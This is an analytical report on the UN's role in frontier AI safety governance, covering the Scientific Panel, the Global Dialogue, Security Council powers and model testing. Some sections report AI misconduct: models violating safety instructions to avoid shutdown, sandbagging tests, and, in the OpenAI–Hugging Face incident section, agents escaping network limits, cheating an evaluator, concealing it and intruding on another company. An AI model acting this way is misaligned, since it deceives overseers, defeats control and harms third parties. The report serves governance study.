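# Assessments of the UN's role in frontier AI safety governance

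## The UN bodies that deal with AI, and what controlling frontier risk requires

The United Nations, which has 193 member states, has had two bodies devoted to artificial intelligence since August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly conference on AI governance. Neither can make rules. Think tanks, safety researchers and former negotiators disagree about whether these two bodies, or any other part of the UN, can do much about the worst dangers of the most advanced AI.

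"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. "Catastrophic risk" is the possibility that such systems lead to harm on a very large scale. In the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley, England, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

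Frontier risk usually refers to either misuse or loss of control. Misuse means someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. For example, a small group with little laboratory training might get step-by-step advice from a model on making a virus spread more easily. Loss of control, as the UN's scientific panel uses the term, means that people cannot count on being able to steer an AI system that acts by itself, limit what it does or switch it off. An example would be a software agent that copies itself onto computers its developer does not run and keeps working after the developer tries to shut it down. The basic reason for involving an international body is that a virus or a runaway agent that starts in one country could spread to others.

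### Three jobs

Controlling risks like these takes at least three kinds of work, and an organisation can be good at one and hopeless at another.

Controlling frontier risk requires someone to assess the evidence on what AI systems can do, how likely the harms are, and where experts disagree. The assessors need expertise and enough independence that governments which distrust each other will accept their findings.

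Controlling frontier risk requires testing the systems. Testers need engineers, computing power and access to the models, ideally before release and with the safeguards off. Reading published research cannot replace testing, because companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders do not. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes to do this work.

If the evidence and tests indicate an intolerable risk, states have to agree on limits and enforce them. That requires power over states and, through them, over companies. Inspectors must be able to check whether a developer is complying, and a developer that refuses to comply must face penalties.

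Other accounts divide the work into more functions. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) also covers standard-setting and the spread of the technology to poorer countries. Maas and Villalobos, cited by Natorski, surveyed 47 proposals for global AI institutions and sorted them by seven functions, including emergency response. One of the extra functions is capacity-building, which means helping countries get the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use, test and regulate AI. It matters a great deal at the UN because it is the main reason many developing countries take part.

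The white paper also cautions about borrowing from the agencies that oversee aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, because AI systems are decentralised in a way that those fields are not. This is true of AI in general but only partly true of frontier AI. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a summary of the panel's findings, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's top clusters and produced more than half of the notable models of 2025. An inspector would therefore have few places to inspect, at least until a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. But those places are in countries powerful enough to refuse inspections.

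### What each UN organ can do

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, spreads power very unevenly among its organs.

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss almost anything, commission studies, set up subsidiary bodies and control the UN's own budget, but outside the UN's internal affairs it can only make recommendations. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and most others need a simple one. If a question of peace and security calls for action, the Assembly must refer it to the Security Council. The Assembly therefore produces "soft law", commitments that states may honour but that no court or inspector enforces. Natorski finds that multilateral work on AI as a whole follows the same pattern, in which companies and civil society take part but states make the decisions and the commitments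 remain soft.

The General Assembly can draw wide attention to AI. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), the Assembly's president counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the general debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022. But even a clear majority in the Assembly does not change anyone's legal duties.

Unlike the other UN bodies that deal with AI, the Security Council can bind member states. It has fifteen members, and under Article 25 of the Charter every UN member agrees to carry out its decisions. To use its strongest powers, the Council must first determine that a "threat to the peace" exists. The Charter does not define the phrase, so nothing in the text prevents the Council from applying it to an AI system. The Council could then order states to cut economic relations or communications with an offender, and if that failed, it could authorise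 force. On paper, it could order all states to stop supplying chips to a particular developer, though each government would have to impose the order on its own companies.

The obstacle to using the Security Council is its voting rule. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against. The United Nations' *Voting System*, a guide to the Council's procedure, adds that a permanent member with doubts can abstain and let a resolution through. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement, but not from decisions on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto enforcement measures against itself. Most frontier developers work in the United States and China, which both have this veto, so the Council can bind nearly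 every other state on AI but can bind these two only with their consent.

The Secretary-General has no vote and no power of command. The Charter calls the post "chief administrative officer", and Article 99 lets its holder bring to the Security Council's attention anything that may threaten international peace. The Secretary-General can also make proposals, appoint advisers and call people together. The present arrangements on AI began with this office, although it is the weakest of the UN bodies that deal with the subject.

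States could also negotiate a treaty under UN auspices. It would bind the ones that joined.

### From an advisory body to a resolution

In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres formed a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose members served in a personal capacity. Its interim report set out guiding principles. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 were party to none, including 48 of the 54 in the African group. Nearly every argument for a UN role cites the figure of 118.

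One of the seven initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so only G7 members could have taken part in all seven. The count shows which countries took part in these discussions of AI, but not whether including the rest of the world would have made frontier systems safer. The Advisory Body argued separately that rules that do not cover the whole world invite a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which developers and governments drift towards the weakest standard.

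*Governing AI for Humanity* made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It discussed an international AI agency only in its reflections on institutional models.

The panel and the dialogue moved fastest. Later in September 2024, world leaders adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, a set of commitments on digital technology annexed to the UN's broader Pact for the Future. Its paragraphs on AI, reproduced by the UN's telecommunications agency in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, committed states to create both bodies "within the United Nations". Negotiations over the details ran from January 2025 until 26 August, when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without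 a vote.

The resolution established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). Both are more limited than the Advisory Body had asked for.

| | Advisory Body's recommendation, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's regular output | An annual report and quarterly digests on AI for development | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs as the Panel sees fit |
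| New risks between reports | Ad hoc reports on emerging risks | No separate provision; updates to the Assembly up to twice a year |
| Frequency of the dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | Voluntary sharing of incidents that overstretched state agencies | No mention |
| Staff | A new AI office in the Secretariat | Support "within existing resources and mandates" |

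The second and fourth rows show the gaps that matter most for frontier risk. A body that monitors a fast-moving technology needs a way to issue warnings between scheduled reports and a forum for discussing incidents. The resolution does not forbid either. The Panel could use a thematic brief as a warning, and states could raise an incident at the Global Dialogue, but neither is required to do so.

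The two bodies are also short of money. The Assembly gave them no budget of their own and invited voluntary contributions, on condition that these be public. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported experts' concern that technology firms might fund, and so influence, the body meant to assess them. The donors that Fudan University found in the Panel's first report were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one foundation, the Omidyar Network. This somewhat eases the concern about corporate influence but gives less assurance that funding will last, because donors can stop giving. The Assembly may also reconsider both mandates at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

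The consensus of August 2025 did not last. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members by a vote, over strong American objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). In late November an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The United Kingdom said the vote showed a lack of consensus, and the European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process in advance, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

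### What the mandates leave out

Critics and supporters alike tend to describe the two mandates from memory, and the wording repays a closer look.

The Panel and the Global Dialogue do not cover military AI. In the resolution's preamble, the UN General Assembly notes that it and the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". The Global Digital Compact already had the same limit, but Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that negotiators made it explicit for the two bodies only in June 2025. A preamble normally guides how a resolution is read and does not impose obligations, but the Panel has observed the limit, and Fudan University notes that its first report put military AI and lethal autonomous weapons outside its scope. The General Assembly handles those matters in other resolutions, such as 79/239.

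The Assembly did not define "military purposes", and Chatham House asked what would happen to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. A general-purpose model is dual-use almost by definition. On a natural reading, the Panel may examine whether a commercial model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, or whether its developer could lose control of it, but not what an army does with the same model. The military exclusion would therefore leave most of the misuse and loss-of-control problem within the Panel's remit, but it would remove the important risk that competing armed forces rush to deploy systems they do not fully understand.

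The Panel also may not prescribe policy, and this limit is in the operative text. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula also used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that reviews climate science. The Panel may report that a given safeguard fails under attack, but it may not tell governments to ban the models that rely on it. *The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the mandate as "strictly scientific" and "non-political". In practice, the distinction between findings and advice is less strict. According to Fudan University, the same report pointed to a future need for incident reporting and more independent third-party testing, which is close to advice.

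The least noticed limit on the Panel is that its task is only to synthesise and analyse "existing research". It has no laboratory and no right to see models, question companies or demand data. The Assembly therefore gave it the first of the three jobs, but not the means to do the second.

The Global Dialogue is meant for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, to support the UN's development goals and help close digital divides. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is one of seven listed topics. The meeting ends with a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs. The closest thing to negotiation comes in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second session, in New York, are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas". Those would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact but would not set any limits.

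The resolution does not mention catastrophic risk, but it does not exclude it either. The word "risks" occurs once, in the phrase "opportunities, risks and impacts", and "frontier" does not occur at all. The Panel is free to write about loss of control, or to write about other subjects instead, such as farming.

### Four assessments

Outside judgements of all this fall roughly into four lines.

- The UN is indispensable because it is universal: Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, argue that a problem which crosses borders demands collective action, and UN News (2025) made much of all 193 member states having a say for the first time.
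- The UN is useful for evidence and capacity-building and should stop there, a position that goes further than the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), with its plea for a panel that is "objective and technocratic", but starts from the same instinct.
- The UN duplicates better forums, such as the AI summits and the G7, although the American Enterprise Institute's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* presents the Global Dialogue as a complement to the G7's work on AI.
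- The UN is powerless over the states and firms that matter, which is close to the view of Chatham House, whose verdict on the new bodies was "mostly powerless", with some hope that they might still shape agendas and norms.

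## Whether the UN's scientific panel can give governments reliable warning

The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel calls the body a global "early-warning system and evidence engine". Resolution 79/325 gives it a narrower task, which is to synthesize existing research once a year, with briefs in between if the members want to write them. By December 2026 the Panel had published a preliminary report, a brief on one serious incident and a brief on capacity-building, which is enough to compare its work with the UN's description.

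### How the forty members got there

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and Guterres sent a list of 40 to the General Assembly. The selectors looked for expertise in AI and related fields, but also had to balance regions, disciplines and genders, include people from developing countries and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality. The United States and China therefore have two members each, and the other 36 come from countries that build few or no leading models.

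According to the UN account of the meeting on 12 February 2026, 117 states approved the list of Panel members, the United States and Paraguay opposed it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected only to the Russian expert, whom its delegate linked to a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom voted for the list but urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

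At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he describes a trade-off: governments trust bodies that represent them and respond to their priorities, but scientific findings lose credibility once governments can interfere with them. The IPCC manages this through layers of procedure in which governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. In the talks on the AI panel, developing countries wanted a light channel through which governments could guide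 its administration, and richer countries opposed any. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that let the panel's members write their own rules.

The appointments do not seem to have weakened the Panel's expertise much. Oweke calls the membership "an impressive array of experts", and the criticisms of its first report are mostly about method. The missing rules have done more harm, as the later disputes over independence show. Keeping governments out also makes it easier for them to disown the Panel's findings. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which makes the summaries harder for them to disown afterwards. No government has approved anything the AI panel has written, and the United States can say that it opposed the Panel from the start.

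That drawback is probably worth accepting in a body meant to give warnings. The American Enterprise Institute argued in October 2025 that international bodies that work by consensus among states cannot keep up with a fast-changing technology or respond in time to a crisis. That criticism fits the Assembly, but the Panel does not need states to agree on its text. The Panel published its first report four months after its first meeting.

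### What the preliminary report says about catastrophe

In that report, dated July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave two main routes: novices could use AI for malicious work in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will follow their instructions, and evidence is accumulating that some already do not. To avoid being shut down, AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests. GDN Online quoted Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities grow.

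The executive summary gives no probability or date for any of this. The phrase "may lead to" could mean anything from a remote chance to a likely one, and a government would want to know which when deciding how much to spend on the problem.

The Panel's pages on testing partly explain the vagueness. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Models sometimes memorise the answers to published tests. Some can detect when they are being tested, so a model could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately scoring badly. The Panel calls the result an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may not have solid evidence until it is too late to use it.

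The report also became outdated quickly. It cited a study that found the length of software tasks leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Frontier risk takes up a fairly small part of the report. It comes under "security, systems and environmental implications", one of seven domains. That domain fills about three of the eighteen pages of domain findings and also covers electronic waste, water use and synthetic media. Passages elsewhere on testing and agents are also relevant to frontier risk, but most of the report concerns health, education, farming, jobs, human rights and culture.

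Critics disagree about whether the Panel gives frontier AI safety too little attention or too much. The American Enterprise Institute had asked beforehand whether the UN wanted first-rate safety research or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits, and doubted that one initiative could deliver both. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the Panel gave too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* went further, arguing that warnings of existential risk work as free advertising for the industry and distract from the people who decide how to build these systems.

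The page count supports the first complaint, and the Panel's choice of headline supports the second. On the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives as the "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. Tucker and colleagues are still right that the Panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so a reader cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the interests of the Panel's best-known members.

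The breadth is also part of what the Panel's supporters voted for. After the February vote, China's delegate asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran's said that developing countries must be heard. A panel limited to loss of control would have found it much harder to win 117 votes. But thematic briefs are a better way to raise an alarm than a yearly report covering so many subjects, and the Panel used its first brief to raise one.

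### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The Global Dialogue closed in Geneva on 7 July 2026. Four days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and reports that OpenAI did not notice it for days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology.

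The online summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* traces the behaviour back to May. During cybersecurity training and evaluations, agents got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They compromised parts of both companies' systems, and no human directed the individual steps. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. After an independent investigation, METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

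The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face disclosed that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but found no sign of changes to its public models.

The Panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. In the press release, UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions which together could lead to loss of control:

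- a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what humans intended
- the capability to pursue that goal
- an environment that allows it

Bengio said all three conditions "came together in a real system, not a laboratory", and the facts support him. The agents had a goal other than honestly attempting the task, they were good enough at hacking to achieve it, and OpenAI's network had security holes.

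The Panel did not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing, and it warned against treating that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments to consider, but made no recommendations.

The incident has two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. The first, which the Panel calls the "default interpretation", is that OpenAI neglected basic security. An expert named Saxe told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach. If this explanation is right, developers need to isolate their tests more securely. The second, which the Panel considers the graver concern, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break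 safety rules and conceal it. In that case, better isolation would only delay further breaches, because a more capable agent will look for another weakness. The agents' attempts to hide their cheating are evidence for the second explanation, since a weakness in a network does not explain why an agent would conceal what it did. But the incident involved one company's agents in tests that assigned them hacking tasks, so it cannot show how common such goals are elsewhere.

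The brief was late as a warning, coming ten weeks after the intrusion ended, nearly ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed it, and some weeks after METR had reported. When the Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, agents at OpenAI had been evading their restrictions since May, and the Panel had no way of finding out. Others had given more specific warnings much earlier. IST ran exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants responded to loss of control at a frontier AI lab, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

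The brief did explain what had happened and why it might matter, and it came from a body that answers to no company or government. Such an explanation is more useful to some governments than to others. The US Senate could call METR's president as a witness, and one of its subcommittees did so nine days later (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Most governments have no such expert to call on, and the Panel itself found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical skill to assess frontier models.

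### Two assessments with one chair

Bengio has also led the International AI Safety Report, the expert review that came out of the 2023 Bletchley summit.

| | The Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Agreement among governments at the Bletchley summit; commissioned by the UK government |
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | Over 100 experts, under Bengio as chair |
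| Secretariat | UN technology office, with staff from two UN agencies | UK AI Security Institute |
| States behind it | 117 voted for the membership | More than 30 have nominated expert advisers |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |
| Timing | Preliminary report July 2026, next annual report May 2027, briefs as needed | Full editions January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them |

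One argument for merging the Panel's review with the older one is that both draw on the same research and need the same scarce experts, and the Panel does not pay its members. A government that receives two reports can also quote whichever suits it. A single report would combine the older review's technical depth with the UN's claim to speak to everyone, which matters to the Panel's supporters. Newsday quoted Guterres as saying that the Panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

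A merged report, however, would probably inherit the wider scope, and frontier risk would have to compete for space with farming and jobs. The UK AI Security Institute is the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the report's writers work alongside people who test frontier models. The UN has no equivalent. The narrower review was also quicker to address autonomous agents, the subject that mattered most in 2026. Bengio described their rapid rise as a notable change since the previous edition at a session with ministers on 20 February, before the Panel had met, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

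Keeping both the Panel and the British-backed report would also protect governments if political support for either one weakened. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's mandate from September 2027, and if member states then cut it back or demand a right to approve the Panel's findings, governments will want a second source. The British government could also lose interest in the report it backs.

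A second assessment is worth less, however, if Bengio leads both, because any blind spot of his could appear twice and look like independent confirmation. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) raises a related worry about Bengio's British roles. In April 2025 British officials announced that Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, would receive £720,000 for work on the report without competing bids, and the first reason they gave was that Bengio was the report's chair. Kahl objects that each role may have proper rules while nobody checks how the roles fit together. It would be better to keep both assessments but give them different chairs. The narrower one would do the detailed work on frontier risk, and the Panel would take the findings to the countries that had no part in that work.

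### Money, employers and borrowed evidence

The American Enterprise Institute expected funding to be a weak point. UN work depends on member states, above all the United States, which in 2025 was reviewing its support for all international organisations. The Panel produced its first report without a donation from the US government, using support from three other governments and the Omidyar Network. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel named these donors without giving amounts or conditions, or separating money from help in kind. They want donors to pay into a common pool so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular publication. The institute's other concern, that experts from poorer countries may be unable to spare the time for unpaid work, remains unresolved.

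The members' own connections have caused more trouble. According to Oweke, four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments of every kind had agreed that the Panel should be independent of such firms. Four days after the September brief, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

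Of these two kinds of connection, a salary from a technology company is more serious because it gives a member a direct stake in what the Panel writes about that company. A tie to someone who also funded an AI company is more remote. It might make a member harder on the company, if it reflects the donor's long-standing worry about catastrophic risk, or more lenient, though the September brief did not favour OpenAI.

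Some industry experience is also useful because the companies that build frontier systems hold much of the knowledge about them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommended in 2025 that the Panel have an industry advisory council, balanced by another for civil society, and that each working group include no more than three experts with industry ties.

The UN replies that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Tucker and colleagues answer that the public cannot see those declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues, who say they have no evidence of capture, ask the Panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a committee that can make members stand aside. That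 would take little effort and would settle much of the argument. Ties of this kind are hard to avoid in a small field. One of the five critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has taken money from the Omidyar Network.

Tucker and colleagues also doubted that the Panel was independent of governments, and asked if states could filter its reports as they do the IPCC's summary. The UN says the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct the science. The critics would still like a clearer separation between the secretariat and the Panel's scientific work, because the UN technology office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy aims.

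The hardest problem is the evidence. The Panel relied on developers' assessments of their own products, despite warning against doing so. The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* traced the report's claims about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's programme. The claims may still be true, but the Panel could not check them because it is only allowed to synthesise existing research. For an unreleased model, that often means whatever the developer has published. The Panel could at least say how much confidence it places in each source and, as its job requires, record where its members disagree. The July report offers only a "broad consensus", with a note that no member need endorse every point.

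The September brief was better supported because METR had investigated independently and the Panel could compare METR's findings with the companies' disclosures. No rule guarantees that the Panel will have an independent investigation to use next time.

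## Testing AI systems: the UN, the AI summits and the Global South

The Panel depends on others to test frontier models because the UN has no testers of its own. The testers with access to these models work mainly for the developers and a few governments.

### Who gets to test a frontier model

Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, described how evaluators test AI systems in a submission to the UN's Advisory Body. Evaluators measure what a system can do, how likely it is to do it in different situations, and how closely its behaviour matches what people intended. They may run a fixed set of problems or search for dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"). More thorough tests also examine the model's internals, such as its weights, which outsiders can do only if the developer allows it. Evaluators also have to retest a model when what it can access changes,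 because a model that is harmless in a chat window may become dangerous once it can use the internet.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), regularly test models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, an essay by the former UN development official Gabriel Accascina. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that CAISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A US executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing and does not mention testing. It is unclear how the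 scheme will connect to CAISI's work.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026) write in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the European Union has binding testing requirements for general-purpose models.

The Panel may only review existing research. Even a UN body with a mandate to test AI systems and money for engineers would need developers' permission, because developers do not have to share information in order to sell AI. The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance*, a summary of a 2024 workshop, contrasts this with international aviation. A UN tester might also need permission from the US government. In mid-2026, according to PassBlue, the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's most capable model, then two weeks later cleared about a hundred American institutions to use it.

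### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments built much of their testing capacity through the AI summits. The meetings at Bletchley in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024 led to safety institutes in Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France, among others, according to Kerry's *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly* (2024). At Seoul, sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, promised to red-team their models, protect the weights and publish plans for severe risks before the next summit, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Research ICT Africa, an African think tank, objected in *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* (2025) that such company policies remain voluntary and reflect each developer's own view of the threats.

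Safety was no longer central at the February 2025 summit in Paris, which the French hosts called the AI Action Summit. The joint statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) gave priority to the public interest and digital divides. The United States did not sign it. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke describes a turn towards investment and adoption, with several funding pledges.

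The New Delhi summit, in February 2026, was the first held in a developing country. Delegates discussed drug discovery, translation tools, job losses, online abuse and data centres' power use. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that the United States signed this time, and that analysts had thought the broad agenda made strong pledges unlikely.

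The wider agenda gave countries without frontier developers a reason to attend, but it also meant the theme changed with the host. Oweke concludes that the summits have raised attention and money but struggled to turn promises into lasting coordination. Early signs suggest that the 2027 summit in Switzerland will return to safety and security.

The network of safety institutes continued its technical work but dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

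The Network works on testing methods. Its members and industry representatives met in San Diego in December 2025 to identify best practices for automated testing, and CAISI has since published draft guidance for comment. The members met again in Seoul in 2026. Access to unreleased models still depends on each government's own arrangements. The members also do not always see the Network as a global service. For example, NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, wrote that CAISI would use the discussions to advocate for US interests.

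China is outside the Network and has its own testers. Tanner and colleagues report that, at a UN agency's summit in Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative to pool evaluation resources worldwide.

### What the UN could add

The most modest proposals would have the UN organise work done by others. Participants in the Royal Society's 2024 workshop, held with the Advisory Body and the research programme Responsible AI UK, suggested that the UN could help run future summits, create a common vocabulary and coordinate minimum standards for each state to enforce. Governments cannot compare two test reports if "incident" means something different in each. Participants could not settle on a definition of the word. A crash by a self-driving car, for example, could be a matter for AI regulators, transport regulators or both.

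Apollo Research wanted a UN AI Observatory whose technical staff would hold yearly conferences on the science of evaluation, run a protected channel between national institutes, track incidents and near misses, and perhaps act as secretariat for the summits. Apollo doubted that every country would have sound testing within five years, and wanted the findings to reach countries without it. The Network has since taken on much of the work on methods, so a UN body doing the same would add little. The Observatory's other tasks look more useful, because the Network's ten members cannot easily speak to the rest of the world and the UN is one of the few places where Chinese and Western testers could regularly compare results.

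Camelli and de Mooij, at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, want governments to negotiate a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, with common tests, shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure and basic transparency rules. It would be one of six annexes to a "roadmap" that states would draw up over 24 months. They would give the new UN bodies more to do than the Assembly did. They describe the Panel as defining evaluation protocols and validating safety data, although its mandate is to synthesise research. They also want a negotiated text from the Global Dialogue, which they describe as a non-negotiating format. Tests also go out of date quickly, so a text that takes two years to negotiate would be more useful if it set the risk categories and disclosure rules and left the tests to the institutes.

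A quicker route would be to build on existing documents. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, call for a common UN baseline drawn from sources such as the Seoul commitments and the OECD's AI principles. They also think developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

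Accascina goes furthest and would have the UN take part in testing before release. He proposes creating a small evaluation unit from existing assets, such as the UN's International Computing Centre, and inviting developers to extend to it the agreements they already have with the British and US governments. He asks why the other 191 countries should not have the assurance available to these two. He argues that developers might accept because a UN check would give them a credential to show in every market. As a precedent, he cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, four years after an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had looked impossible.

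Other countries already get part of that assurance. If British testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, users everywhere get the safer model. But those countries have no say in what the testers look for. A UN unit could give them a say. It would have to compete with developers for engineers, though, and keep unreleased models secret inside an organisation that every rival government belongs to. Unlike the nuclear inspectors, who work under a treaty, it would also depend on the goodwill of the companies it was checking.

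Kerry, of the Brookings Institution, argued against most such roles in August 2024, after a draft of the Advisory Body's final report leaked. In his view, existing networks already coordinate work on AI risk, smaller groups of like-minded countries move faster than 193 states with different interests, and a small circle of experts has most of the relevant data. He wanted the UN to concentrate on access and capacity-building, where its development mission and broad membership are advantages.

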